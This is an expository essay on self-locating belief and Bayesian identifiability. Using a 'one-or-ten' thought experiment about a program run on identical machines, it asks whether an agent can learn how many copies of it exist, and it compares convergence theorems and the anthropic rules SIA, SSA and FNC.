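# Whether experience can teach an agent how many copies of it exist

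## Copies, observation streams and the question

A computer program can run on several machines at once. Suppose the program is an agent, meaning that it takes in observations, forms beliefs about its surroundings and acts on them, and suppose every machine gives it the same observations. Each running instance then has the same evidence it would have if it were the only one. Can such an agent learn from experience how many instances of it are running? The usual account of learning from evidence suggests that it cannot, because the agent would expect the same experience whatever the number. Whether this is right depends on details such as what the agent can remember and whether the fact that it is running at all counts as evidence.

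Philosophers came to the question through puzzles about duplicate people. Zuboff (1990), in *One Self*, traces his interest to a 1961 conversation with a school friend about the idea that, if the universe is infinite, the two of them should be sitting at infinitely many identical cafeteria tables. He went on to imagine a scientist who keeps your brain and an exact duplicate of it on one operating table and feeds both the same signals. Cosmology also raises the possibility of duplicates. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, points out that if the universe is infinite and chance processes can produce a brain in any given state, then every possible human brain state occurs somewhere with probability one.

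Some physicists face a related problem. They explain the small value of the cosmological constant (one of the fixed numbers in the laws of nature) by supposing that there are many universes with different values, few of which could contain observers. Barlow (2025) explains in *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers* that testing this idea against the measured value requires knowing how observers should reason when the hypothesis under test affects how many of them exist. Programs make the problem more practical. Barlow remarks that an artificial reasoner would remove some quibbles about the philosophers' stories, since an experimenter could control exactly what it observes and erase its memories completely.

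### The one-or-ten case

A *copy* is a running instance of the same agent, with the same program and the same memories at the moment of copying. Copies' memories can differ afterwards if one copy observes something that another does not. *Exact duplicates* are copies whose observations and memories have been the same up to now. An *observation stream* is the sequence of everything one copy has observed and can remember. A *copy-count hypothesis* is a hypothesis about how many copies exist.

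One example, the one-or-ten case, is enough for most purposes. An operator has ten identical machines, numbered 1 to 10 on the outside of their cases. She tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she starts a program on machine 1 and leaves the other nine off, and if it lands tails, she starts the program on all ten. The program starts with an accurate description of this procedure in its memory, but no information about how the coin landed. So before considering any evidence, the program assigns probability one half to there being one copy and one half to there being ten.

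Each machine also runs a simulated room, where the program can look around and act. A lamp in the room flashes red or green once a minute. The colours look random to the program, but every machine computes them from the same starting number, so they come up in the same order on all of them. Any random choices the program makes also come from a starting number that all the machines share. Bostrom describes this arrangement for two computers, where identical programs with identical virtual surroundings, started in the same state on deterministic machines, go through the same sequence of states in lockstep. The copies stay in lockstep even when they act, so if one walks over to the lamp, all ten do, and all ten see the same thing when they get there.

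A copy cannot see the coin, the other machines or the number on its own case, and it cannot send or receive messages. These restrictions exclude two kinds of clue. Some clues, like the number on the case, differ from copy to copy, so copies that could read them would no longer be exact duplicates. Others are the same for every copy but depend on how many are running, like a meter for the whole building's electricity, which would show a higher figure with ten machines than with one. Real programs might well have access to either kind, but the example leaves them out to find out what experience can do without them.

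The number of copies here means the number of running instances. Whether ten instances in the same state would also have ten experiences is a separate dispute. Bostrom argues that each brain would have its own experience, while Zuboff argues that all the brains would share a single one.

### How many, which one, and what next

"How many copies of me exist?" is easy to confuse with "Which of them am I?" and "What should I expect to see next?" An agent can know the answer to one of these questions without knowing the answers to the other two.

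An agent can know how many copies of it exist without knowing which one it is. In Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, Dr. Evil is in a battlestation on the moon, about to destroy the Earth, when he receives a message from people who never lie. They have put a duplicate of him in a replica of the battlestation, and the duplicate's experiences match his at every moment. The duplicate is reading the same message, and they will torture him unless he surrenders. Dr. Evil now knows that exactly two people are in his state of mind, but not which of them he is. Elga argues that he should take seriously the possibility that he is the duplicate. An agent can also know which copy it is without knowing how many there are. In the one-or-ten case, a program told that it was on machine 1 would still not be certain how many copies there were, since machine 1 runs whichever way the coin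 falls.

It is harder to say what a copy should expect next when the copies are about to have different experiences. Zuboff's two brains have had the same experience so far, and then one registers a jab in the back and the other a familiar voice. If the experience up to now has been yours, should you expect the jab or the voice? Zuboff's answer is both, since he holds that a single subject has all the experience there is. The one-or-ten case avoids this difficulty because the next flash of the lamp is the same on every machine, so a copy can predict it without knowing which machine it is on or how many are running.

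Philosophers call a complete way that things might be a *possible world*. David Lewis argued that someone could know exactly which possible world was actual and still have something left to learn. In his story, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) quotes at length, two gods know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. In John Perry's example, an amnesiac named Lingens, lost in the Stanford library, reads a biography of himself and a detailed account of the library, and still does not know who or where he is.

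Philosophers represent this kind of ignorance with *centred worlds*, each made up of a possible world, an individual in it and a time. At any given moment, the one-or-ten case has two possible worlds and eleven centred ones, one for the world with one copy and ten for the world with ten. Barlow writes centred worlds as pairs, in which the first member describes the world and the second gives the observer's location. The operator needs probabilities only for the first member, and the fair coin supplies them. A copy needs probabilities for the pairs, and Barlow stresses that these can't be derived from the operator's probabilities using the axioms of probability alone. Deriving them requires a further principle, and people disagree about which one to use.

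Elga's principle is that an agent should give equal credence to centred worlds that belong to the same possible world and feel the same from inside. In his argument, researchers duplicate a man called Al in his sleep and also toss a coin that has a 10% chance of heads. When Al wakes, his credence in heads should be 10%. It should stay at 10% if he learns that he is Al, because the duplication happens however the coin lands. Elga holds that it should also be 10% if Al learns only that either he is Al and the coin fell heads, or he is the duplicate and it fell tails. These three credences are consistent only if Al gives equal credence to being Al and to being the duplicate.

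Elga supports the last of the figures with a variant in which the researchers let only one of the two men wake, Al on heads and the duplicate on tails. Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, object that this reasoning is circular because one of its assertions depends on the principle Elga set out to prove. The problem may be that, for the man who wakes, being awake is equally likely on heads and on tails only if he was equally likely to be either man to begin with.

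Who is right makes little difference to the question of how many copies exist. An even split gives each of the ten machines a tenth of whatever probability the ten-copy world has, and an uneven split would divide the same total differently. Elga's principle does not fix that total. He explicitly limits it to predicaments within the same possible world, because applying it across worlds would oblige you to think you are as likely to be a brain in a vat as not.

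The Sleeping Beauty problem is the standard small case in which the number itself is uncertain. Elga (2000) introduced it to the philosophical literature in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*. Researchers put Beauty to sleep for two days and toss a fair coin. They wake her briefly, once on heads and twice on tails, and after each waking they give her a drug that makes her forget it. She knows all this in advance. When she wakes, how strongly should she believe that the coin landed heads? One answer is 1/2, because the coin is fair and she knew all along that she would wake. Another is 1/3, because if the researchers repeated the experiment many times, about a third of the wakings would follow heads. Bostrom (2006), in *Sleeping beauty and self-location*, found opinion still split between these answers and rejected both. The drug plays the same role as copying in the one-or-ten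 case, since it gives Beauty two wakings with the same memories. Barlow uses one mathematical model for both a single sleeper on successive days and identical reasoners in separate cells at the same time.

### When evidence settles a count

There is nothing mysterious in general about learning how many of something there are. The standard tool is Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds. An agent's *prior* is the probability it gives to a hypothesis before taking some piece of evidence into account, and its *posterior* is the probability afterwards. The *likelihood* is the probability that a hypothesis gives to the evidence. For two hypotheses A and B:

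posterior odds of A to B = prior odds of A to B × (likelihood on A ÷ likelihood on B)

Suppose an urn contains either one ball, numbered 1, or ten balls, numbered 1 to 10, and you give each possibility a probability of one half. You draw a ball, read its number, put it back and draw again. The first draw is a 1. This was certain with one ball in the urn and had probability 1/10 with ten, so the odds move from 1:1 to 10:1 in favour of one ball, or a probability of about 91%. A second 1 makes the odds 100:1, and a third makes them 1000:1. Drawing any other number, such as a 4, rules out the one-ball hypothesis, which gave that draw probability zero. If the urn held ten balls, you would probably see another number soon, because the chance of drawing only 1s is one in ten after the first draw and one in a thousand after the third.

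The painted numbers make this possible. If the balls were blank, every draw would be blank under either hypothesis, so the two likelihoods would be equal and the odds would not change. The one-or-ten case looks like the urn with blank balls.

The numbered balls can be replaced with people. In *Incubator*, a story from *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption*, a chapter of Bostrom's *Anthropic Bias*, a machine tosses a coin in an otherwise empty world. It then creates either one dark room containing a black-bearded man, or two dark rooms, one containing a black-bearded man and the other a white-bearded man. Later the lights come on. A man who sees that his beard is white knows that there are two rooms. A man who sees that his beard is black should become less confident that there are two rooms than he was in the dark, because a white beard would have made him certain of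 it. How confident he should have been in the dark is disputed, and depends on whether existing at all is evidence of many observers. But the men can learn something when the lights come on only because their beards differ, and exact duplicates all have the same beard.

### Learning the truth and predicting well

A quantity is *learnable* if the posterior for its true value tends to 1 as observations accumulate, whichever value is true. A program that is always certain there are ten copies has not learned this, even if it is right, because it would believe the same if there were only one. The number of balls in the urn is learnable. If there is one ball, the odds in favour of one grow tenfold with every draw, and if there are ten, a number other than 1 eventually turns up and rules out one ball.

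Learning which hypothesis is true is different from predicting the next observation well. Someone who has learned for certain that a coin is fair will still guess wrong on about half of the tosses. Conversely, a person who listens to the same radio station for a year can get very good at predicting what comes on at seven o'clock without learning how many other radios are tuned to it.

The lamp in the one-or-ten case gives a numerical example of this. Suppose the program considers two hypotheses, that 70% of the lamp's flashes are red in the long run and that 30% are, and starts with even odds between them. It watches ten flashes, treating them as independent, and seven are red. Each red flash multiplies the odds in favour of the 70% hypothesis by 7/3 and each green flash divides them by 7/3, so the odds become (7/3)⁴, or about 30:1. To forecast the next flash, the program averages the two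 hypotheses' predictions, weighted by their posterior probabilities, and gets a 69% chance of red. If the true figure is 70%, that is already close to the best forecast anyone could make without knowing how the machines compute the colours.

The calculation did not use the number of copies. A program that assigned a 1% probability to there being ten copies would forecast 69% after those ten flashes, and so would a program that assigned 99%. Only one of these programs is close to the truth about the copies, but observing the lamp cannot reveal which, because their forecasts are always equally good.

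## Why identical streams leave the odds unchanged

The program's forecasts of the lamp were the same whatever it believed about the number of copies. A short argument shows that watching the lamp cannot change its beliefs about that number either. The argument has four premises:

1. The hypotheses differ only in the number of copies.
2. Under every one of these hypotheses, each copy has the same probability of receiving any given observation stream, whatever the agent does.
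3. The agent's evidence is the content of its own stream.
4. The agent changes its credences only by conditioning on that evidence, using Bayes' rule.

It follows that the odds between the hypotheses never move. Write *e* for everything the agent has observed so far. Then:

posterior odds of ten copies to one = prior odds × (probability of *e* with ten copies ÷ probability of *e* with one copy)

= prior odds × 1

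The first line is Bayes' rule, which premises 3 and 4 allow the agent to apply only to *e*. Premise 2 makes the ratio equal to 1. The calculation doesn't use premise 1, but without it the result might not be about copies. If the ten-copy hypothesis also included a claim about the weather, the odds would concern the weather as much as the copies. Premise 1 is also the usual reason for believing premise 2. If two worlds differ only in how many sealed-off machines are running, it is hard to see why a copy in one should expect to see anything different from a copy in the other.

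In the one-or-ten case, a single starting number fixes the lamp colours on all the machines. The probability that at least one copy sees twenty red flashes in a row is therefore the same as the probability that any particular copy does, and neither depends on how many are running, so seeing such a run does not favour ten copies over one. If every machine chose its lamp's colours separately, ten copies would have ten chances of seeing something unusual, and it would be worth considering whether an unusual observation favours ten.

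### A thousand flashes

The two earlier hypotheses about the lamp were that 70% of its flashes are red in the long run and that 30% are. The operator's coin is independent of the lamp, so combining these with the two copy-count hypotheses gives four possibilities, each with a prior probability of 25%. Suppose that seven of the first ten flashes are red, and 700 of the first 1,000.

| Hypothesis | Before any flashes | After 10 | After 1,000 |
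|---|---|---|---|
| 70% red, one copy | 25% | 48.4% | 50% |
| 70% red, ten copies | 25% | 48.4% | 50% |
| 30% red, one copy | 25% | 1.6% | almost 0 |
| 30% red, ten copies | 25% | 1.6% | almost 0 |

After 1,000 flashes the odds in favour of the 70% hypothesis are (7/3)⁴⁰⁰ to 1, a number with 148 digits. The odds between one copy and ten are still 1:1, because the exact sequence of colours was equally improbable with one copy and with ten (less than one chance in 10²⁶⁵, even if the 70% hypothesis is true). The result doesn't depend on starting from even odds. If the operator had used a coin with a one-in-five chance of tails, the program's odds would have started at 4:1 against ten copies and stayed there.

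### Classes of equivalent hypotheses

Hypotheses are *observationally equivalent* if they give every possible observation stream the same probability, whatever the agent does. *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (Florens and Simoni, 2021) uses the term the same way for parameter values that give the data the same distribution, and groups equivalent values into classes. The table has two such classes, one for each hypothesis about the lamp, each with two members.

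Evidence can shift probability from one class to another, but within a class every hypothesis keeps its original share. For a hypothesis *h* in a class *C*:

P(*h* given *e*) = P(*h* given *C*) × P(*C* given *e*)

Here P(*h* given *C*) is the share of the class's prior probability that belonged to *h*. The formula holds because *e* is equally probable under every member of a class, so Bayes' rule multiplies all their probabilities by the same number.

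San Martín and González (2010), in *Bayesian identifiability*, work through an example in which an observation has two possible outcomes. Hypothesis *a*₁ gives the first outcome a probability of 1/2, while *a*₂ and *a*₃ both give it 1/3. If the prior probabilities are 50%, 40% and 10%, the first outcome changes them to 60%, 32% and 8%, and the second changes them to about 43%, 46% and 11%. Either way, *a*₂ remains exactly four times as probable as *a*₃. San Martín and González conclude that it is not worth calculating separate posteriors for *a*₂ and *a*₃, and that a statistician should replace them with a single hypothesis. This is sensible advice for someone who only wants to describe the data, but an agent might have other reasons to care how many copies of it exist.

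The same holds for a much longer list of hypotheses. Suppose a program considers every possible number of copies, and gives one copy a probability of 1/2, two copies 1/4, three copies 1/8 and so on. If these hypotheses are observationally equivalent and independent of everything else the program is unsure about, its probabilities for them after a million years of observation will be exactly what they were at the start, however much it learns about the lamp and the room.

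The independence matters because the number of copies could gain or lose probability if the prior tied it to some theory that the agent could test. Similarly, in San Martín and González's example, the probability of *a*₂ fell from 40% to 32% when the first outcome occurred, because its whole class became less probable. The fair coin rules out such a tie in the one-or-ten case.

### Why experiments do not help

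Scientists often intervene when observation alone can't settle a question, because two hypotheses can predict the same passive observations but different results from an intervention. Suppose the simulated room contained a button that turned the lamp blue if more than three machines were running. A program would have to press the button to learn anything from the lamp about the number of copies, and after one press it would know which way the coin had landed. Premise 2 excludes such buttons, because it covers everything the agent might do.

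A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random, in light of everything observed so far. Given a policy, the probability of a whole history of actions and observations is a product of two factors:

(probability of each action, given the history up to then) × (probability of each observation, given the history up to then and the latest action)

The policy determines the first factor, and the policy is part of the program, which is the same whether it runs on one machine or ten. Premise 2 makes the second factor the same as well. So the ratio of the two likelihoods is 1 for every policy, including those designed to expose the number of copies and those that change as results come in.

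The program might, for instance, time itself on a long calculation, because ten machines on one power supply might run more slowly than one. This would be a good experiment if the machines did share a supply and the program had access to an outside clock. But then the timings would have different probabilities under the two hypotheses, and premise 2 would be false. An agent can discover by experiment that its surroundings carry information about the number of copies, but if they carry none, no experiment can provide it.

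### Non-identified parameters

Statisticians have long known about this kind of problem. They call a parameter *non-identified* if different values of it give the observable data the same distribution. San Martín and González use the example of a medical test whose results nobody can reliably check. The share of people who test positive depends on three unknowns: how common the disease is, how often the test detects it, and how often the test correctly clears a healthy person. If 26% of people test positive, it could be that 10% have the disease and the test is right 80% of the time for both sick and healthy people, or that 20% have it and the test is right 90% of the time. Both combinations predict 26%, so testing another million people in the same way would not help to decide between them.

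Gustafson (2005), in *On Model Expansion, Model Contraction, Identifiability and Prior Information*, classifies models by the set *A* of parameter values that share their data distribution with at least one other value. A model is *fully identified* if *A* is empty, *essentially identified* if *A* has members but the prior gives them a total probability of zero, so the agent is certain that the true value is not in *A*, and *nonidentified* if the prior gives *A* a positive probability. In the one-or-ten case, the count can be one or ten, and both values belong to *A*. The prior probability of *A* is therefore 1, the highest possible, and the model is nonidentified.

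Bayesian statisticians have disagreed about how much this matters. Dennis Lindley remarked in 1971 that it caused them "no real difficulty", since anyone with a prior can apply Bayes' rule and get a posterior. Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, agrees that the calculation is always possible if the prior is a genuine probability distribution, but argues that there is "no Bayesian free lunch", because the data are uninformative about certain quantities, whose prior and posterior distributions are identical. The number of copies in the one-or-ten case is one such quantity.

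San Martín and González go further and warn that calculating a posterior for a non-identified parameter can mislead people into thinking they have learned about it. Their warning is compatible with Lindley's remark, because a program can correctly report a 50% probability of ten copies after 1,000 flashes even though it would be a mistake to treat the flashes as support for that figure.

### What the convergence theorems cover

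According to the four-premise argument, a program could follow Bayes' rule forever and never learn how many copies of it are running. This does not conflict with several well-known theorems, which show that under certain conditions a Bayesian learner will find the truth, or that learners with different priors will come to agree. Each theorem either assumes that the data can distinguish the hypotheses or draws a conclusion only about future observations.

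Joseph Doob published one of the earliest of these theorems in 1949. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) gives a complete proof. In the theorem, the true parameter value is drawn at random from the prior, and independent observations are then drawn from the distribution for that value. If different parameter values always have different distributions, and some technical conditions hold, then there is a set of parameter values with total prior probability 1 for which the theorem guarantees learning: when the true value is in this set, the posterior concentrates around it with probability 1 as observations accumulate.

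Miller's proof shows why the distributions have to differ. A standard result about conditional expectations implies that the learner's estimates converge to some limit. To show that the limit is the truth, Miller uses the fact that an endless series of observations reveals how often every kind of outcome occurs, and so reveals the distribution. If only one parameter value has that distribution, this determines the value. In the one-or-ten case, the program's credence in ten copies does converge, since it stays at one half throughout. An endless series of flashes would also reveal how often the lamp is red, but that frequency is equally compatible with one copy and with ten, so the program can't infer the number from it.

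A program that moves around and acts does not receive independent observations from a fixed distribution, so Doob's theorem in this form does not strictly apply to it. *Remarks on consistency of posterior distributions* (2008) looks at versions for observations whose distributions vary, and finds that they are closely connected with *orthogonality*. Two hypotheses are orthogonal if one gives probability 1 and the other gives probability 0 to some set of infinite data sequences. The copy-count hypotheses are at the opposite extreme, because any given set of sequences has the same probability under all of them.

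Statisticians can still use Doob's theorem in a non-identified model if they first merge the equivalent hypotheses. *Consistency of mixture models with a prior on the number of components* (2022) does this for models that treat a population as a mixture of several groups. These models are not identified because swapping the groups' labels changes nothing in the data. The proof merges the different labellings, then applies Doob's theorem to show that the posterior converges on the truth up to a relabelling. Doob's theorem likewise applies to the lamp if the program merges the one-copy and ten-copy versions of each hypothesis. The theorem then guarantees that the program will learn the right class, but implies nothing about how probability is divided within that class.

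Gaifman and Snir (1982), in *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*, prove a more general result about hypotheses expressed in a formal language. Their learner tests one simple sentence after another, such as "the 13th toss lands heads", and updates its probability for a more complicated hypothesis. Under certain general conditions, if a true hypothesis starts with a probability above zero, that probability tends to 1. For this to hold for every hypothesis in the language, the tested sentences have to *separate* the possible worlds, meaning that for any two different worlds, at least one tested sentence is true in one and false in the other. A copy in the one-or-ten case can test "the 13th flash is red" but not "nine other machines are running", so if two worlds have the same flashes but different numbers of copies, every sentence it can test is either true in both or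 false in both.

Philosophers sometimes set up the problem of learning so that the data eventually contradict every false hypothesis. In *Mechanical Turkeys*, Belot describes a learner who receives an endless stream of data and has a list of the streams it might turn out to be. If the learner gives every stream on the list a positive probability, conditioning leads it both to identify the true hypothesis and to predict the next data point well. Belot treats these as separate problems, but here success at one brings success at the other because each hypothesis is itself a data stream. One copy and ten copies, however, can produce the same stream, in which case no data will ever contradict the false hypothesis.

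In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about predictions. Suppose Ann and Bob have different priors and receive the same data, and Ann gives a positive probability to any event if Bob does. According to QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, Bob should then be certain that their probabilities for the whole future path of the data will become arbitrarily close. *Compatible Measures and Merging* (Lehrer and Smorodinsky, 1996) likewise defines merging as growing agreement about future events, which are all further observations of the same process. The theorem concerns the mechanism that produces the data only so far as it affects what Ann and Bob will see.

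Suppose Ann and Bob are two programs in the one-or-ten case, with the same two hypotheses about the lamp. Ann starts with a 90% credence in the 70% hypothesis and a 10% credence in ten copies, while Bob starts with 10% and 90%. Before any flashes, Ann gives red a 66% probability and Bob gives it 34%. After seven reds in ten flashes, their probabilities for red are about 70% and 61%. After 700 reds in 1,000, their forecasts are the same to more than a hundred decimal places, but their credences in ten copies are still 10% for Ann and 90% for Bob.

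A commenter on the LessWrong post *Understanding the merging of opinions with increasing information* gives an example in which someone tosses a coin repeatedly and reports only heads. Either the coin is double-headed, or it is fair and the reporter is leaving out the tails. Two listeners who start with opposite 2:1 odds between these explanations will still have opposite 2:1 odds after any number of reports. The commenter says this case violates the theorem's conditions because the source may be unreliable. But if the data are the reports rather than the tosses, the theorem seems to apply. Both listeners come to expect that every future report will be heads, while still disagreeing about the tosses that aren't reported.

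Bayesians often use merging theorems to answer the complaint that priors are subjective. *Another Approach to Consensus and Maximally Informed Opinions with Increasing Evidence* (Stewart and Nielsen, 2018) summarises their reply as the claim that initial subjectivity is "of mere transient significance". This is a good reply for the lamp, but Ann and Bob's disagreement about the number of copies is permanent. Agreement about the parameter requires a stronger result, which *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) derives from Doob's theorem. That derivation again assumes that different parameter values have different data distributions. Ray Solomonoff's theorem about a universal learner, like Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, is about predicting observations.

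### Slow learning and bad priors

An agent can also fail to learn a quantity because the evidence is weak. Suppose a fault made the lamp red 51% of the time with ten machines running and 50% of the time with one, and the program knew this. It would usually learn very little from a thousand flashes. But about 23,000 flashes, or sixteen days' worth, would on average bring the odds to 100:1 in favour of the true number, and more flashes would raise them without limit. The same holds for any difference between the two percentages, however small, but if they are equal, no number of flashes will change the odds.

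Gustafson shows how estimates worsen as the difference between two groups shrinks to zero. He considers two imperfect tests, both of unknown accuracy, for exposure to a health risk. Testing a single population involves five unknowns, and the results can determine at most three. Testing two groups separately involves six unknowns and gives enough data to estimate all six, provided exposure is more common in one group than in the other. In one example, about 30% of people overall are exposed and the sample contains 2,000 people. The typical error in estimating that 30% is about 12 percentage points when the groups' exposure rates differ by 10 points, roughly double the error when they differ by 20. The error grows without limit as the difference shrinks. With no difference, the method must fail completely, because otherwise researchers could learn the accuracy of their tests by dividing people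 into groups with a coin toss.

A badly chosen prior can also prevent learning. Gaifman and Snir call a prior dogmatic if it gives a hypothesis zero probability, which then stays at zero whatever the evidence. Miller discusses a related criticism of Doob's theorem, that its guarantee is worth little if the prior puts all its weight on a single value. Choosing a less dogmatic prior solves this problem. If the program began with a one-in-a-million credence that the lamp is red 70% of the time, 700 reds in 1,000 flashes would still make it practically certain of this, whereas a one-in-a-million credence that ten copies exist would stay at one in a million.

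Only a prior that assumes the answer fixes this. San Martín and González give the example of measurements whose mean is the absolute value of an unknown number, so the data reveal its size but not its sign. A prior that excludes negative numbers makes the number identified, but only because it assumes the sign. The equivalent for the program would be to start out certain that there are ten copies.

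### Which premises can be denied

Anyone who thinks that the program can learn the number of copies, or that it should not start from even odds, has to reject one of the four premises.

Premise 1 is false of many hypotheses that people care about. A theory that implies more copies usually implies other things too, and evidence about those can favour the theory. The case for rejecting Premise 1 is strongest when the prior gives a definite reason to connect the number of copies with something testable. The operator's coin gives no such reason.

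The objection to premise 2 is physical. Real machines may provide clues, such as the reading on the building's electricity meter, and real copies might exchange messages or come to have different memories. Whether any of this helps an agent learn how many copies exist depends on the details. Someone who rejects premise 2 should be able to describe an observation, or a statistical pattern in a series of observations, that is more likely with one number of copies than with another.

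Premise 3 leaves out the fact that the program exists. If having more copies makes the program more likely to be among the observers, then seeing the lamp at all is evidence for ten copies, whatever the lamp's colour. On one version of this view, the program should start at 10:1 in favour of ten copies rather than at even odds. The flashes would still leave those odds unchanged, because they are equally likely with one copy or ten.

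Premise 4 can be doubted because conditioning is a rule for learning which possible world is actual, and it is less clear how to apply it when an agent is also unsure where in the world it is. Some people think that Sleeping Beauty learns nothing new when she wakes, but that her credence in heads should still fall from 1/2 to 1/3. They must reject premise 4, and they need another account of how credences should change.

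## Whether existing is evidence of many copies

Premise 3 of the argument limits the program's evidence to the content of its observation stream, such as the colours of the lamp and the results of its experiments. But the program also knows that it is running, and ignoring this would sometimes be a mistake. Suppose the operator started no machines on heads and one on tails. A program that found itself running could be certain that the coin had landed tails, even though it could never have observed heads.

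Barlow discusses a less extreme example, a single universe whose physical constants might or might not have suited life. If one theory gives observers a 90% chance of arising and an equally plausible theory gives them 10%, an observer should favour the first by nine to one. Both of the rival rules he studies give this result, though he finds it "somewhat remarkable" that observers can learn from their own existence when they could not have observed their absence.

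In the one-or-ten case, at least one copy runs however the coin lands, so the fact that some copy exists is not evidence for either number. People disagree about whether *this* copy is more likely to exist if there are ten.

### Three rules

Neal (2006) compares the main answers in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*. Let P(*h*) be the prior probability of a copy-count hypothesis *h*, and let D(*h*) be the number of observers who have exactly your evidence if *h* is true. Each answer is a rule that gives *h* a weight, and your credence in *h* is its share of the total weight.

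- The *self-indication assumption* (SIA) weights each possible world by the number of observers in it who could be you. The weight is P(*h*) × D(*h*).
- The *self-sampling assumption* (SSA) is that you should reason as if drawn at random from the observers of a chosen *reference class* in the actual world. If the class has C(*h*) members, the weight is P(*h*) × D(*h*) ÷ C(*h*).
- *Full non-indexical conditioning* (FNC), which is Neal's own proposal, is to condition on the fact that someone with exactly your memories exists. The weight is P(*h*) × (probability, given *h*, that there is at least one such person).

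"Non-indexical" means that FNC doesn't use words like "I" and "now". It takes into account what the universe contains but not which part of it is you.

| Rule | Weight of one copy | Weight of ten copies | Credence in ten copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | 1/2 × 1 | 1/2 × 10 | 10/11, or 90.9% |
| SSA, only the copies in the class | 1/2 × 1/1 | 1/2 × 10/10 | 50% |
| SSA, 90 other observers in the class | 1/2 × 1/91 | 1/2 × 10/100 | 90.1% |
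| FNC | 1/2 × 1 | 1/2 × 1 | 50% |

The 90 other observers could be the people who work in the operator's building. If they belong to the reference class, a copy reasons that it could have been any of 91 observers with one copy running, or any of 100 with ten. Being a program in a room with a lamp is therefore much less surprising if there are ten copies. With a million outsiders in the class instead of 90, SSA's answer is almost the same as SIA's.

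So SSA gives anything from 50% to nearly 91% for the same machines and the same coin, depending on who counts as a fellow observer. Bostrom compares choosing a reference class to choosing a prior, which many Bayesians leave to the individual. Neal objects that, unlike a prior, a reference class does not express beliefs about the world, so the choice of class should not affect those beliefs.

SIA avoids this problem. Neal, like Bostrom, treats it as a supplement to SSA. You first multiply each hypothesis's prior by C(*h*), then apply SSA, which divides by C(*h*). The size of the class cancels, provided the class includes everyone who might have had your evidence. With the 90 office workers, the one-copy hypothesis gets 91 × 1/91 = 1 and the ten-copy hypothesis gets 100 × 10/100 = 10, so the odds are still 10:1.

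Neal also tests the rules by imagining a companion who shares all your information and so should agree with you. Suppose the operator sends one human visitor to a randomly chosen copy, however the coin lands, and the two tell each other everything they know. The visitor was going to meet a copy in any case, so she gives heads a probability of one half. The copy, using SSA with only copies in its reference class, reasons that it was certain to get the visit if it was alone and had a one-in-ten chance if it was one of ten. It therefore favours being alone by 10:1, and so disagrees with the visitor even though they have the same information.

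They can agree again if both use a class that contains the copies and the visitor. But each is then half of the class if there is one copy and an eleventh if there are ten, so both favour one copy by 11:2. The visitor, who has only heard that someone tossed a fair coin, is 85% confident that it landed heads. This is close to the reasoning of the Doomsday Argument, according to which humanity will probably die out before there are hundreds of trillions of humans, because you are roughly the 60 billionth. With SIA, the copy's tenfold preference for ten copies cancels its one-in-ten chance of a visit if there are ten, and both the copy and the visitor stay at one half.

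### "Someone saw this" and "I saw this"

FNC depends on how much detail the evidence includes. In Neal's main example, you take part in an experiment, and any number of subjects from 1 to 20 seems equally likely to you. Each subject goes to a separate room and tosses a coin three times. You get heads, tails, tails (HTT). What should you now believe about the number of subjects?

Neal rejects conditioning on the fact that some subject recorded HTT, which would make twenty subjects about 7.4 times as probable as one. You had to record some sequence, so recording HTT shouldn't affect your view of the number of subjects. But your recruitment should. If the experimenters were drawing from a fixed pool of people, they were twenty times as likely to recruit you if they wanted twenty subjects as if they wanted one. The probability of *n* subjects should therefore be *n*/210, which rises from about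 0.5% for one subject to 9.5% for twenty.

You can get this answer from the fact that *you* joined and recorded HTT. Neal instead adds everything else you remember to the evidence, such as your schooling and your taste in music. Any given subject has a tiny chance of matching all of this, so the chance that at least one of *n* subjects does is almost exactly *n* times as large. "Someone with all my memories recorded HTT" then gives the same result as "I recorded HTT", because there is almost certainly only one such person.

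Barlow finds the same confusion in a 2007 paper on cosmology by the physicists James Hartle and Mark Srednicki. In their model, the universe goes through cycles, and observers in one cycle know nothing about the others. Suppose there are 1,000 cycles, and observers almost certainly arise in each. In one theory all the cycles are red, and in an equally plausible rival, one is red and 999 are blue. You look around and see red. Hartle and Srednicki's formula gives the mostly blue theory a probability of about 1/2, because someone almost certainly sees red under either theory. Barlow's answer is 1/1001, because only one observer in a thousand would see red if the mostly blue theory were true.

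Barlow shows that the first answer can't be right. If "we exist and see red" is almost certain on the mostly blue theory because someone sees red, then "we exist and see blue" must be almost certain too. These events can't both happen, yet their probabilities add up to nearly 2. The mistake is to condition only on "someone saw red", which follows from the actual observation, "I saw red", but contains less information.

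Barlow also proves that the two kinds of conditioning agree when no two observers can see the same thing, provided the first-person version uses SIA's weights. This is why Neal's rice pudding example works. Exact duplicates are the opposite case, because every detail one copy could add to its description of itself is also true of the others. Neal recommends considering only universes too small to be likely to contain two observers with the same memories. Ten programs running in lockstep violate that restriction, so FNC's answer of 50% in the one-or-ten case comes from a situation Neal would prefer to exclude.

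### Private coin flips and predictable changes of mind

FNC's answer changes if the copies can tell themselves apart. Suppose each machine also has its own random source, and each copy sees three private coin flips. A lone copy has a 1/8 chance of seeing any particular sequence. With ten copies, the chance that at least one sees it is 1 − (7/8)¹⁰, or about 74%, which is about 5.9 times as high. So a copy that sees HTT, or any other sequence, favours ten copies over one by 5.9 to 1.

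| Private flips remembered | FNC's odds for ten copies | Credence in ten copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 50.0% |
| 1 | 2.0 | 66.6% |
| 2 | 3.8 | 79.1% |
| 3 | 5.9 | 85.5% |
| 5 | 8.7 | 89.7% |
| 10 | 9.96 | 90.9% |

For *k* flips, the odds are 2*ᵏ* × (1 − (1 − 2⁻*ᵏ*)¹⁰) to 1, which is also the average number of different sequences that ten copies will see. FNC therefore counts distinguishable copies, whereas SIA counts all copies. The FNC odds approach 10:1 as the number of private flips grows, because copies become less likely to see the same sequence.

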